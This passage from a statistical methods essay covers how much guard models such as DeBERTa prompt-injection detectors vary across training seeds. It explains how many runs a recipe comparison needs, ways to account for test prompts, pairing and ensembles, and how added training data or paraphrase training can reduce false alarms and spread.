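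Fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. Applying BECON to Llama-2-7B took 5.7 hours on Nguyen and colleagues' hardware, so two more seeds would have added about half a day per recipe, plus the time for the attacks. Most encoder guards are far smaller than Llama-2-7B. When limited compute rules out more runs, researchers can still publish the result as a finding about two checkpoints.

Another defence of single-run comparisons is that some effects are too large to be luck. The 419 extra training prompts cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the prompts written for PIDS-Bench from 48.1% (with a seed spread of 8.6 points) to 0.1% (with a spread of 0.2 points). One run of each version would almost certainly have shown the improvement. On Qwen2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that BECON with only one of its two components reduced the harmfulness score by 11 to 27 points, depending on the dataset,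 with a seed spread of at most 1.5 points.

But whether an effect is large depends on the spread between seeds, which one run of each recipe can't estimate. RepNoise's first-seed lead of 24.7 points was about as large as the best of these improvements, and it disappeared with the next seed. Using the spread measured for a similar recipe is risky too. RepNoise and BECON were applied to the same base model and tested with the same attack and questions, yet their seed spreads in that setting were 20.1 and 0.8 points. A researcher who had measured only BECON's spread would have ruled out chance as an explanation for RepNoise's lead.

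A single run is appropriate when the checkpoint is a finished product. A company choosing between two released detectors will deploy those exact weights, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. Shire and Kim treat the released detectors in PIDS-Bench this way. They report intervals to account for the limited number of test prompts, but no spread across seeds. The comparison stays valid until a developer retrains one of the products, and the company then needs to test the new version.

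The difficulty comes when researchers use a released product to explain why one kind of detector behaves differently from another. DeBERTa-PI, a released prompt-injection detector, flagged 82.5% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 77.3% of those written for the benchmark. Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety model, also flagged a smaller share of the written prompts than of the public ones. Shire and Kim interpret DeBERTa-PI's result as a sign that training specifically on prompt injections causes more false alarms on public prompts than on written ones.

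The 5.2-point gap is about 2.4 times its item-sampling error, so DeBERTa-PI probably treats the two kinds of prompt differently. But in Shire and Kim's five DeBERTa runs, the same gap had a spread of about 10 points across seeds, and its average was in the opposite direction. If the gap varies even half as much under DeBERTa-PI's training recipe, retraining with a new seed could easily reverse it.

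## How many training runs a comparison needs

Training each recipe several times lets researchers tell a better recipe from a lucky run. The number of runs they need depends on how much scores vary across seeds and how small a difference they want to detect. For the DeBERTa prompt-injection detectors of Shire and Kim, three or four runs per recipe can be enough on ordinary prompts, but answering a reasonable question about false alarms can take 18 or more.

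### The basic calculation

Suppose a researcher trains two recipes n times each and compares their average scores. Let σ be the seed spread, and assume for now that it is known and the same for both recipes. Each average has variance σ²/n, so their difference has standard error σ√(2/n). At the 5% significance level, the researcher concludes that the recipes differ if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the recipes are equally good, the researcher will wrongly conclude that they differ 5% of the time.

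Let δ be the smallest true difference that the researcher wants to detect. Power is the probability of a significant result when the true difference is δ. The observed difference is then normally distributed around δ, and it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below δ only 20% of the time. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off of 1.96:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

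Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², or about 15.7σ²/δ².

The number of runs needed quadruples if the difference to be detected halves or the standard deviation across seeds doubles. If the two recipes have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula.

DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the 872 harmless prompts from public collections has a seed spread of 0.0525. By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 18 runs per recipe (17.3 rounded up), or 36 in total. F1 on the ordinary test set has a seed spread of only 0.0008, so detecting a difference of 0.002 takes 3 runs per recipe (2.5 rounded up).

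With one run of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is σ√2. The two runs must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, before seed variance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is about 14.5 percentage points for the false-positive rate and 0.0022 for F1. A true difference of 2.77σ would pass this test only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be 3.96σ, or nearly 21 percentage points for the false-positive rate.

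This table applies both formulas to DeBERTa's false-positive rates on different harmless prompts:

| Harmless prompts | Seed spread (points) | Runs per recipe to detect 5 points | Smallest credible gap between two single runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 5.25 | 18 | 14.5 |
| Written for the benchmark | 8.55 | 46 | 23.7 |
| Both of these sets combined | 4.74 | 15 | 13.1 |
| Reformatted | 6.17 | 24 | 17.1 |

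Testing each detector on more prompts would hardly reduce the number of runs needed. At most 9% of the variance on the public prompts comes from prompts that change independently, so even an unlimited supply of similar prompts would only cut the number from 18 to 16.

The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which recipe to deploy. Researchers sometimes use the difference they have already observed, which can require an impractical number of runs. For example, DeBERTa and DistilBERT differ by 0.3 points on the prompts written for the benchmark, and confirming a difference that small would take more than 10,000 runs of each. A developer would do better to ask whether the two could differ by five points.

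### Correcting for a small number of runs

The formula treats σ as known, but researchers usually estimate it from the same runs they are comparing. The cut-off then comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in that estimate. For two recipes with n runs each, the distribution has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The cut-off is 2.78 standard errors with three runs per recipe, 2.31 with five and 2.03 with 18.

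Adding one run per recipe to the formula's answer is usually a good enough correction. It raises the requirement from 18 runs to 19 for false alarms and from 3 to 4 for F1. The extra run matters more for F1, because three runs per recipe would give only about 63% power.

Researchers with a fixed budget can reverse the calculation and find the smallest difference that they would detect 80% of the time. These figures include the t correction:

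| Runs per recipe | In units of σ | DeBERTa's false alarms, public prompts | DeBERTa's F1, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 16 points | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 11 points | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 7 points | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 5 points | 0.0007 |

Too few runs also make significant results misleading. With three runs per recipe and a seed spread of 5.25 points, a difference in false alarms must reach about 12 points to be significant. If the true difference is five points, the comparison will miss it about 85% of the time, and a measured difference that is significant will usually be more than twice the true one.

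A repeat of the experiment could also easily fail to reach significance. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, points out that an exact repeat has the same power as the original. Berrar studied comparisons across many datasets and in cross-validation, where a result with p = 0.01 has about a 75% chance of being significant again, and one just below 0.05 has little better than an even chance.

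### How poorly a few runs estimate the spread

The formula is only as good as the value of σ that goes into it. If k runs have a standard deviation of s and their scores are normally distributed, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for the true spread. Since the required number of runs is proportional to σ², the error in that number is the square of the error in the spread:

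| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | The same for the number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

DeBERTa's spread comes from five runs, so the 18 runs per recipe could really be anything from 7 to about 140.

Estimates from three runs also tend to be too low. Under the same assumptions, s is smaller than σ 63% of the time and less than half of σ 22% of the time. A researcher who trusted an estimate that low would plan less than a quarter of the runs required.

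The 2.77σ rule needs a similar correction when σ is estimated from only a few earlier runs. The multiplier rises to 3.9 with five earlier runs and to 6.1 with three. Using the five-run multiplier, two new single runs would have to differ by about 21 points on the public harmless prompts, not 14.5.

Three seeds are a common standard, and papers that use a single seed often recommend three. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), for example, recommends three or more when discussing two models that scored 0.736 and 0.709 on a Bashkir-language task. Three runs of each model would have 80% power to detect a gap of that size only if the spread across seeds were below about 0.009. The paper did not measure that spread, so it is unclear whether three seeds would be enough.

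Three runs per method can be enough when the effect is large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a small language model, with three seeds for each. The average share of problems solved on the first attempt differed by 4 to 5 points, and the worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other by at least 3.3 points. The spread within each method was far smaller than the gap between them.

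In *Phantom Gains* (2026), three seeds were enough to show that one training method helped on the 175 problems tested, but not whether another helped or hurt. Both methods train a language model on its own answers. The net gain is the number of problems the model learns to solve minus the number it can no longer solve. With the first method, the three seeds gave net gains of 8, 6 and 12 problems, and the 95% t interval for the average gain is 1 to 16. With the second, which treats the model's most common answer as correct, the first seed gave a net gain of 9 and the next two gave net losses of 10 and 6, and the interval is −27 to 23.

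### Seed budgets based on measured spreads

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study of speech recognition from September 2026, turns its measured seed spreads into a budget for future comparisons. The researchers also measured how unequally each of their six fine-tuned models served different groups of speakers. One of their measures is a ratio, the word error rate for the worst-served group divided by the rate for the best-served group. For this ratio, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* gives these numbers of runs per system, at 80% power:

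| Groups compared | Seed spread of the ratio | Runs to detect a difference of 0.5 | Runs to detect a difference of 1.0 | Smallest credible gap between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |

The number of runs needed, estimated from the same six models, therefore ranges from 1 to 94, depending on the groups and the size of the difference. An estimate of 1 makes sense only if the spread is already known, because the spread cannot be estimated from a single run of each system. The researchers warn that the entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude and interpret the 94 as "more than anyone will train".

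Expanding the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the interval based on resampling the recordings nine times narrower, but reduced the seed spread only from 1.27 to 1.22. Changing the training data had more effect in another case, where going from 460 hours of clean speech to a more varied 960 hours reduced the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.5 between ethnic groups from five to one. The spread measured for one recipe is therefore a poor guide to the spread for another, even when only the training data differ.

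In a 2026 study of reasoning in Greek, researchers spent weeks comparing training datasets for a 36-billion-parameter language model before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reports that the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, a range of 7.7 points. The usual error bar for a test of this size, which covers only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points, and the paper describes the variation from training as about twice as large.

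This result invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They calculated that confirming their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures use 90% power, which replaces 0.84 in the formula with 1.28. They could not do enough runs for either. One effect of 6.9 points held up because they had measured it across 15 independently trained models.

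The standard deviation across seeds in the Greek study was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also don't look normally distributed. Two runs scored nearly the same, while the third did much worse on logic questions and often left out the answer line the test required. If about one run in three fails like this, the failure rate would be more useful than the standard deviation.

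Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs, requires similar numbers of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to a measured seed spread of about 5 points. It takes 16 runs per configuration to detect a 5-point improvement, 44 to detect a 3-point improvement, and 99 to detect a 2-point improvement. According to the paper, neither variation between prompts within one evaluation nor fluctuation during a training run can replace the seed spread in this calculation.

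Even a well-estimated seed spread describes only one recipe with fixed settings. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that comparisons between whole families of models, such as two architectures, should vary all the training settings as well as the seed, because changing only the seed covers a small and biased part of each family. This objection applies to a claim that encoders make better guard models than decoders, but not to a developer's choice between two fully specified recipes.

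### Combining seeds and test prompts

If the claim concerns only a fixed set of test prompts, the simplest valid method is to calculate one score per training run and compare those scores with a t-test, because the run is the unit of replication. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states this principle for its own test, whose 200 questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

A claim about new prompts of the same kind must also allow for the choice of prompts. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. It starts with a grid that has a row for each run and a column for each test item, with each cell showing whether that run got that item right. The procedure has four steps:

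1. Draw as many runs as the grid contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way, and use the same drawn items for every run.
3. Calculate each recipe's average score on the drawn runs and items, and take the difference.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences estimates the uncertainty from runs and items together.

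Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, both using text with the pronouns swapped. One method continued training existing models on this text, and the other trained new models on it from scratch. Using 25 pretraining runs for each method, they measured bias with sentences about 60 occupations. The new models appeared less biased, with a correlation of 0.19 between the model's pronoun choices and real employment statistics, compared with 0.26 for the models that were trained further. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations would therefore have been far too confident that the methods differed.

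DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the public harmless prompts, averaged over five runs, has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of seeds and 1.4 points from the choice of prompts. If the two are roughly independent, the total standard error is √(2.3² + 1.4²), or about 2.7 points.

The Multi-Bootstrap is reliable only with many runs as well as many items, and three or five runs are too few. Resampling k runs gives an estimate of the variance of their average that is, on average, (k − 1)/k of the true value, and it doesn't widen the interval as the t distribution does. With three runs of one recipe, a bootstrap interval over seeds would typically extend about 1.6 standard errors either way, while the t interval extends 4.3. With few runs, a t-test on the run averages is safer.

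A mixed-effects model separates the sources of variation explicitly. For run i and prompt j, a simple version is

yᵢⱼ = μ + β·xᵢ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is 0 for one recipe and 1 for the other, so β is the difference between recipes. The random effect aᵢ raises or lowers all of a run's scores, bⱼ reflects the difficulty of the prompt, and eᵢⱼ covers everything else. If y is a yes-or-no verdict, a logistic version of the model is more suitable.

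Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, show how to test for a difference by fitting the model with and without β and comparing how well each version explains the data. Adding another term can show whether the difference depends on a property of the input, such as how hard it is to read. A guard-model developer could use this to check whether a new recipe helps more with legal text than with chat.

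Their simplest model has a term for each test sentence but none for each training run. It would understate the uncertainty for guard models, where a run can misclassify whole groups of prompts together. A better model would include aᵢ and a separate run effect for each group of similar prompts, but no model can estimate these effects well from only three or five runs per recipe.

Separating the sources of variance also shows whether to spend money on more runs or more test items. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated them for two designs of small game-playing agents, training each design with 30 seeds and testing on 64 maps. Detecting a 10-point difference on those maps would take 11 seeds per design, and a 5-point difference would take 43. Estimating the average difference to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the claim covered only those maps, but 178 if it extended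 to new ones. Adding maps would be a much cheaper way to support the broader claim. Guard-model researchers face the same choice when they want to generalise from a few sources of harmless text to all the text users might send.

### When pairing by seed helps

Many researchers use the same list of seeds for both recipes and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two recipes have equal spreads and their scores have a correlation of ρ across shared seeds, the variance of these differences is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of runs falls by the same factor:

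n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

If the results of paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, pairing would reduce the number of runs needed per recipe from 18 to 2, before the t correction. Pairing would not change the number if the correlation were zero, and would increase it if the correlation were negative.

Pairing can work very well when a seed fixes something that affects both alternatives in the same way. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two tax policies in an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds. Correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one policy goal, the paired analysis gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change in wealth inequality on the Gini scale. Treating the same 44 simulations as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

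Pairing runs by fine-tuning seed doesn't seem to reduce the number of runs needed by much. Shire and Kim paired their detectors by seed when testing the effect of extra harmless training prompts. Their published spreads and p-values for the public harmless prompts imply a correlation between paired runs of about 0.03 for both DeBERTa and DistilBERT. Five pairs are too few to rule out a strong correlation, but a weak one is plausible because adding training prompts changes the shuffled order, so the two runs in a pair mainly share the initial weights of the classification head. Those weights had little consistent effect by themselves in the BERT experiments.

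*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) also found that sharing a seed added almost nothing to the correlation between runs, in this case with two training methods for an image model. Scores on individual images had an average correlation of 0.878 between runs of different methods that shared a seed, and 0.876 between those that did not. Both correlations were high because many of the same images were difficult across runs.

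*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing whenever there is doubt. It gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ₁ + σ₂, but the correct value is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is smaller. Pairing reduces this only if the paired scores are positively correlated. It also has a small drawback when there are few runs, because five pairs leave four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for two independent groups of five. If the correlation is zero, this makes the confidence interval about 20% wider.

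The disadvantage of pairing is greater for tests based on ranks or on reversing the signs of the differences. With five pairs, such a test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. This is why Shire and Kim's rank test did not reach significance even on the prompts written for the benchmark, where the extra training prompts nearly eliminated DeBERTa's false positives. An unpaired rank test on the same ten runs would have given p = 0.008. The paired test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

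Pairing is more promising when both recipes share a base model or a data split. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in each of their 25 BERT models before and after further training on text with swapped pronouns. Bias, measured as a correlation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models, but it fell in most of them after the extra training. The paired Multi-Bootstrap gave an average reduction of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

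### Testing several stress sets

Comparing recipes on several stress sets raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, two equally good recipes will show at least one significant difference 23% of the time, and with ten tests, 40% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five stress sets, each test uses the 1% level, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.58. The number of runs needed to detect a 5-point difference on the public harmless prompts then rises from 18 to 26, or to 30 with ten stress sets. Every run can be tested on every set, so the noisiest set usually determines how many runs are needed in total.

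Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies it separately within seven families of related comparisons. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. This correction is reasonable for a first search through many stress sets, where a few false positives do little harm.

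Researchers can avoid many of the extra training runs by naming one stress set as the main test before they see any results. Averaging over several sets reduces the spread if results on different sets are unrelated, but it can hide a serious weakness on one of them.

A correction for multiple comparisons isn't always necessary. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports 95% t intervals over five fine-tuning seeds for many separate cases without correcting for their number. The paper claims that an effect occurs broadly, so it treats each case as another replication and warns against reading any single interval as a significant result. A guard-model paper could also omit the correction if it claimed a general improvement, but not if it singled out the one stress set where the new recipe did better.

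### Planning for the worst run

A developer who will train and deploy only one checkpoint may care less about the average than about the chance of a bad run, which takes more runs to estimate. If a share q of runs is bad, the probability of seeing at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem, a researcher needs 14 runs if it affects one run in five, 29 if it affects one in ten, and 59 if it affects one in twenty.

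Five good runs are weak reassurance because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The failure rate is also very uncertain for FoodGuard-4B, where one of three runs was weak against a new jailbreak. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 91%.

Comparing two failure rates takes even more runs. Showing that a new recipe reduces the share of bad runs from 20% to 5% would take about 73 runs of each recipe. When possible, researchers should compare the scores themselves, because classifying each run as good or bad discards most of the information.

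The worst score also depends on the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the worst of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below it. Training more models with the same recipe therefore tends to give a worse minimum, so worst scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

### A practical procedure

1. Run a pilot with five to ten training runs of each recipe, and test every checkpoint on all the stress sets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. Both recipes need a pilot because their spreads may differ greatly.

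2. Estimate the seed spread separately for each recipe and each stress set, and look at the individual scores for signs of occasional failure. Allow for error in the estimate. Planning for a spread that the true value has an 80% chance of staying below would raise DeBERTa's requirement from 18 runs to 42 after a five-run pilot, or to 29 if the same estimate came from ten runs.

3. Set the budget by choosing δ and the main stress set, calculating n, adding one run per recipe and adjusting for the number of tests. If that is too expensive, calculate the smallest difference that the affordable number of runs could detect, and decide whether the experiment is still worth doing. The pilot runs can count towards the total if their spread, not the difference between the recipes, determined n.

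4. Test the difference once, after all the planned runs have finished. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant would produce too many false positives. Use a t-test on the run averages for a fixed test set, in Welch's version if the spreads differ. For a claim about new prompts, use a method that also accounts for the choice of prompts.

5. Report the number of training runs, every run's score on every stress set, and the average difference with its confidence interval. Publishing each run's verdict on each prompt as well would let other researchers estimate the sources of variation and plan their own experiments.

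## Ways to reduce the spread

If the seed spread were halved, a comparison would need only a quarter as many runs, and a bad checkpoint would be less likely. Developers can try to reduce the spread by changing how they train, combining several runs, changing the data or choosing among finished runs.

### Steadier training

Using the stable BERT recipe and re-initializing BERT's top layers both narrowed the spread largely by preventing failed runs. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) changes the optimizer to shrink the gradients from training examples that the model already classifies correctly, so that they conflict less with those from examples it misclassifies. The paper reports greater stability and higher accuracy than existing methods.

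A better optimizer can't determine which feature a classifier relies on when the training data don't distinguish between the candidates. In the toy prompt-injection detector, the weights on intent and on the trigger phrase always get the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them. Even if a better optimizer shrank the gradient further, the seed would still determine that difference, and with it the accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Steadier training should help most with failed runs, which developers can already spot on the ordinary test set.

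### Averaging the scores of several runs

An ensemble runs several checkpoints on the same prompt and averages their scores. Suppose that each of k runs gives the prompt a score with variance σ², and that any two scores have correlation ρ. The sum of the scores has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/k + (k − 1)ρσ²/k = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

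More runs shrink the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

The value of ρ depends on what is allowed to vary. If the recipe is fixed and the seeds are independent, ρ is zero, and five runs cut the standard deviation of the score by 55%. If the base model or the training sample can also vary, all the members share that source of variation, and ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from it.

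*Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) separated these sources by training with five seeds on each of five resampled training sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the variance of the predictions was 0.0099, of which 0.0062 came from the seed and 0.0037 from the training sample, so ρ was about 0.37. Averaging five seeds on one training sample would halve the variance, but more than a third would remain however many seeds were averaged.

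Wang and colleagues also compared single models with five-member ensembles that vote on each answer. These are average F1 scores with 95% intervals over five samples:

| Task | Single models | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| CB (implication) | 62.1 ± 16.9 | 92.7 ± 1.2 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 81.2 ± 12.4 | 93.6 ± 0.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 74.7 ± 18.8 | 82.2 ± 1.3 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 70.3 ± 1.9 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
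| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.5 |
| RTE (implication) | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 85.5 ± 1.1 |

The intervals shrank sharply on the first three tasks, probably because some single runs had failed and the other ensemble members outvoted them. On BoolQ and RTE, where single models were already stable, the intervals did not shrink. The ensembles also used resampled training data and several snapshots from within a training run, so these results don't isolate the effect of averaging over seeds. The tasks are also in-distribution, so they don't show whether ensembling reduces the spread on unfamiliar inputs.

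Voting can fail to reduce that spread even when the seeds are independent. In the earlier example, half of all toy detectors rely more on intent and half more on the phrase, and accuracy on prompts where these two cues disagree has a standard deviation of 22.6 points. If five such detectors vote, the more common kind among them determines the result on each of these prompts, so the ensemble behaves like a single detector of that kind and the spread stays at 22.6 points. Averaging the five detectors' values of z, the number behind the score, reduces the spread to 10.4 points.

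Averaging probabilities is close to voting when most scores are near 0 or 1, as they were for the DeBERTa detector on harmless stress prompts. Guard-model developers should therefore average z instead of probabilities. Voting works well against rare failures, though. If one run in ten mishandles a group of prompts, a majority vote of five runs will mishandle it less than 1% of the time.

### What an ensemble leaves in place

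Averaging runs removes the differences between them, but not the mistakes they share. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs did badly on passive sentences, so an ensemble of them would too. For the same reason, an ensemble of DeBERTa detectors would probably still flag many of the harmless prompts from public collections, but with less variation in the share flagged than among single detectors.

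Runs that start from the same base model tend to share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied reward models, which score a chat model's responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, others built on the same pretraining run also overrated its choice. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed much less, and two of them disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The paper concludes that ensembles over fine-tuning seeds are not diverse enough.

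Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much averaging improves next-word prediction. According to their fitted curve, models that share the first half of their training gain about 63% less from averaging than models trained separately from the start. Pairs that differed only in LoRA adapters, added late in training, gained a quarter to half as much as pairs that had continued training all their weights from the same point. These figures may not apply to guard models, because fine-tuning teaches them a new task, but guard models built on one base model also share most of their training.

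Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement between ensemble members during training, which made the models more diverse but individually worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Using different base models is more promising. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which trains adapters to predict brain activity, ensembles over seeds stopped improving at about 12 members, but adding a member with a different base model still raised accuracy.

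The main drawback of an ensemble is that k runs need about k times as much computation per prompt as one. Five copies of the encoder guard LeanGuard would together have about two billion parameters, a quarter as many as an 8-billion-parameter guard. LoRA adapters can share one base model in memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass through the network. The same computation could instead go to one larger model. In most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the larger model predicted text better than an ensemble of equal total size or training computation. On specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the members disagreed more, the ensemble sometimes did better.

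A cascade can save compute by running a larger classifier only when a smaller one gives an uncertain score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running Gemini on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. A guard-model ensemble could work the same way, but it would not correct confident mistakes by the member that runs first. One DeBERTa run gave about a third of the harmless stress prompts a score of at least 0.9, so if it ran first, the other members would not be run on most of its false alarms.

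### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints avoids the extra compute at inference, because the result is a single model. In a linear classifier such as the toy detector, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging z. In a neural network it is approximately the same if the checkpoints are close together, but it can fail completely if they rely on different features.

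To see how, give the toy detector an intermediate value h = p·x + q·t, where x is again the writer's intent and t the trigger phrase, and let z = v·h. Two runs could learn these weights:

| | p | q | v | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, which relies on intent | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4x |
| Run B, which relies on the phrase | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4t |
| Average of the weights | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

On familiar prompts, x equals t and both runs classify them correctly. The model with averaged weights gives every prompt a z of 0, so it can't distinguish attacks from harmless text. Averaging the two runs' values of z instead gives 2x + 2t, which classifies all familiar prompts correctly.

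The straight-line test that Juneja and colleagues ran on BERT models shows when averaging weights is likely to work, because the midpoint of the line between two models is their average. Averaging should work for runs in the same loss valley and fail for runs separated by a ridge. Their models fell into groups of 88 and 12, so nearly half of all random sets of five would include models from both groups.

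LoRA complicates weight averaging further. Averaging the matrices B and A separately and then multiplying them combines one run's B with another run's A, which were not trained together. Averaging the full updates BA avoids this, but updates from different seeds may be almost perpendicular. In the brain-activity study, the updates from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, although their effects on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The average of 15 such updates would be only about 30% as long as each one, so the averaged model would be much closer to the base model and might lose some of what every run had learned.

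These risks are easy to check because a model broken by averaging will usually do badly on the ordinary test set. But a good score there would not show that averaging had reduced the spread on unfamiliar prompts. To measure that, a developer would have to build several averaged models from separate sets of runs and compare their scores on stress sets.

### Training data that rules out the shortcut

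New training data can remove the ambiguity that lets models trained with different seeds diverge. If the data includes enough harmless prompts that contain the trigger phrase, the toy detector's final weights no longer depend on its initial weights.

Shire and Kim tried this with the 419 harmless prompts that they added to their training data. They wrote the new prompts in much the same style as the harmless prompts written for their benchmark, but removed any overlap with the test sets. These are the false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, with seed spreads over five runs:

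| Harmless prompts | Detector | Original data | With 419 added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% ± 8.6 | 0.1% ± 0.2 |
| Written for the benchmark | DistilBERT | 48.4% ± 7.9 | 1.2% ± 1.1 |
| Public collections | DeBERTa-v3 | 31.4% ± 5.3 | 31.0% ± 5.0 |
| Public collections | DistilBERT | 46.1% ± 6.4 | 39.0% ± 5.5 |

The false alarms and the spread across seeds both nearly disappeared on the prompts written for the benchmark, which the added data had in effect made in-distribution. The spread hardly changed on the public prompts.

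The public prompts seem to contain other features that the detectors associate with attacks. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with instruction-like constructions, such as "act as a" or "run the following script", and 24.7% of the rest. The rate also varied by source, from 4.7% for one collection to 37.0% for another. Shire and Kim found that each effect remained when they controlled for the other.

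Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added prompts of the same kind, and the false-positive rate on the public prompts showed no downward trend. They did not try adding prompts that resemble the public ones. That might well reduce the spread, but again by making a particular kind of input familiar, which developers can do only for inputs they anticipate.

The extra data may also have hurt performance on the four specialised domains. Average F1 there fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT, while F1 on the ordinary test set stayed about the same. If the extra data did not change the seed spread, each drop is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a real decline.

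### Consistency across paraphrases

A guard model should give the same verdict when only the wording of a text changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six released guard models to do this without new human labels. A language model rewrote chatbot responses in several ways and then discarded the rewrites that changed the meaning. The guard model scored each set of remaining rewrites, and LoRA training moved the scores in the set towards a common target.

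Using the mean or median score as the target made verdicts more consistent but lowered accuracy on a standard safety test, partly because the models called more responses safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target based on the shape of the score distribution. They used the 25th percentile of the safety scores if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few looked much less safe. For roughly symmetric scores they used the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

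For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the rate at which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on a response fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The 44.5% is an unweighted average of the rates for responses that the model had confidently called unsafe (50%), been unsure about (83%) and confidently called safe (0.25%), so it doesn't estimate how often paraphrasing changes verdicts in ordinary use.

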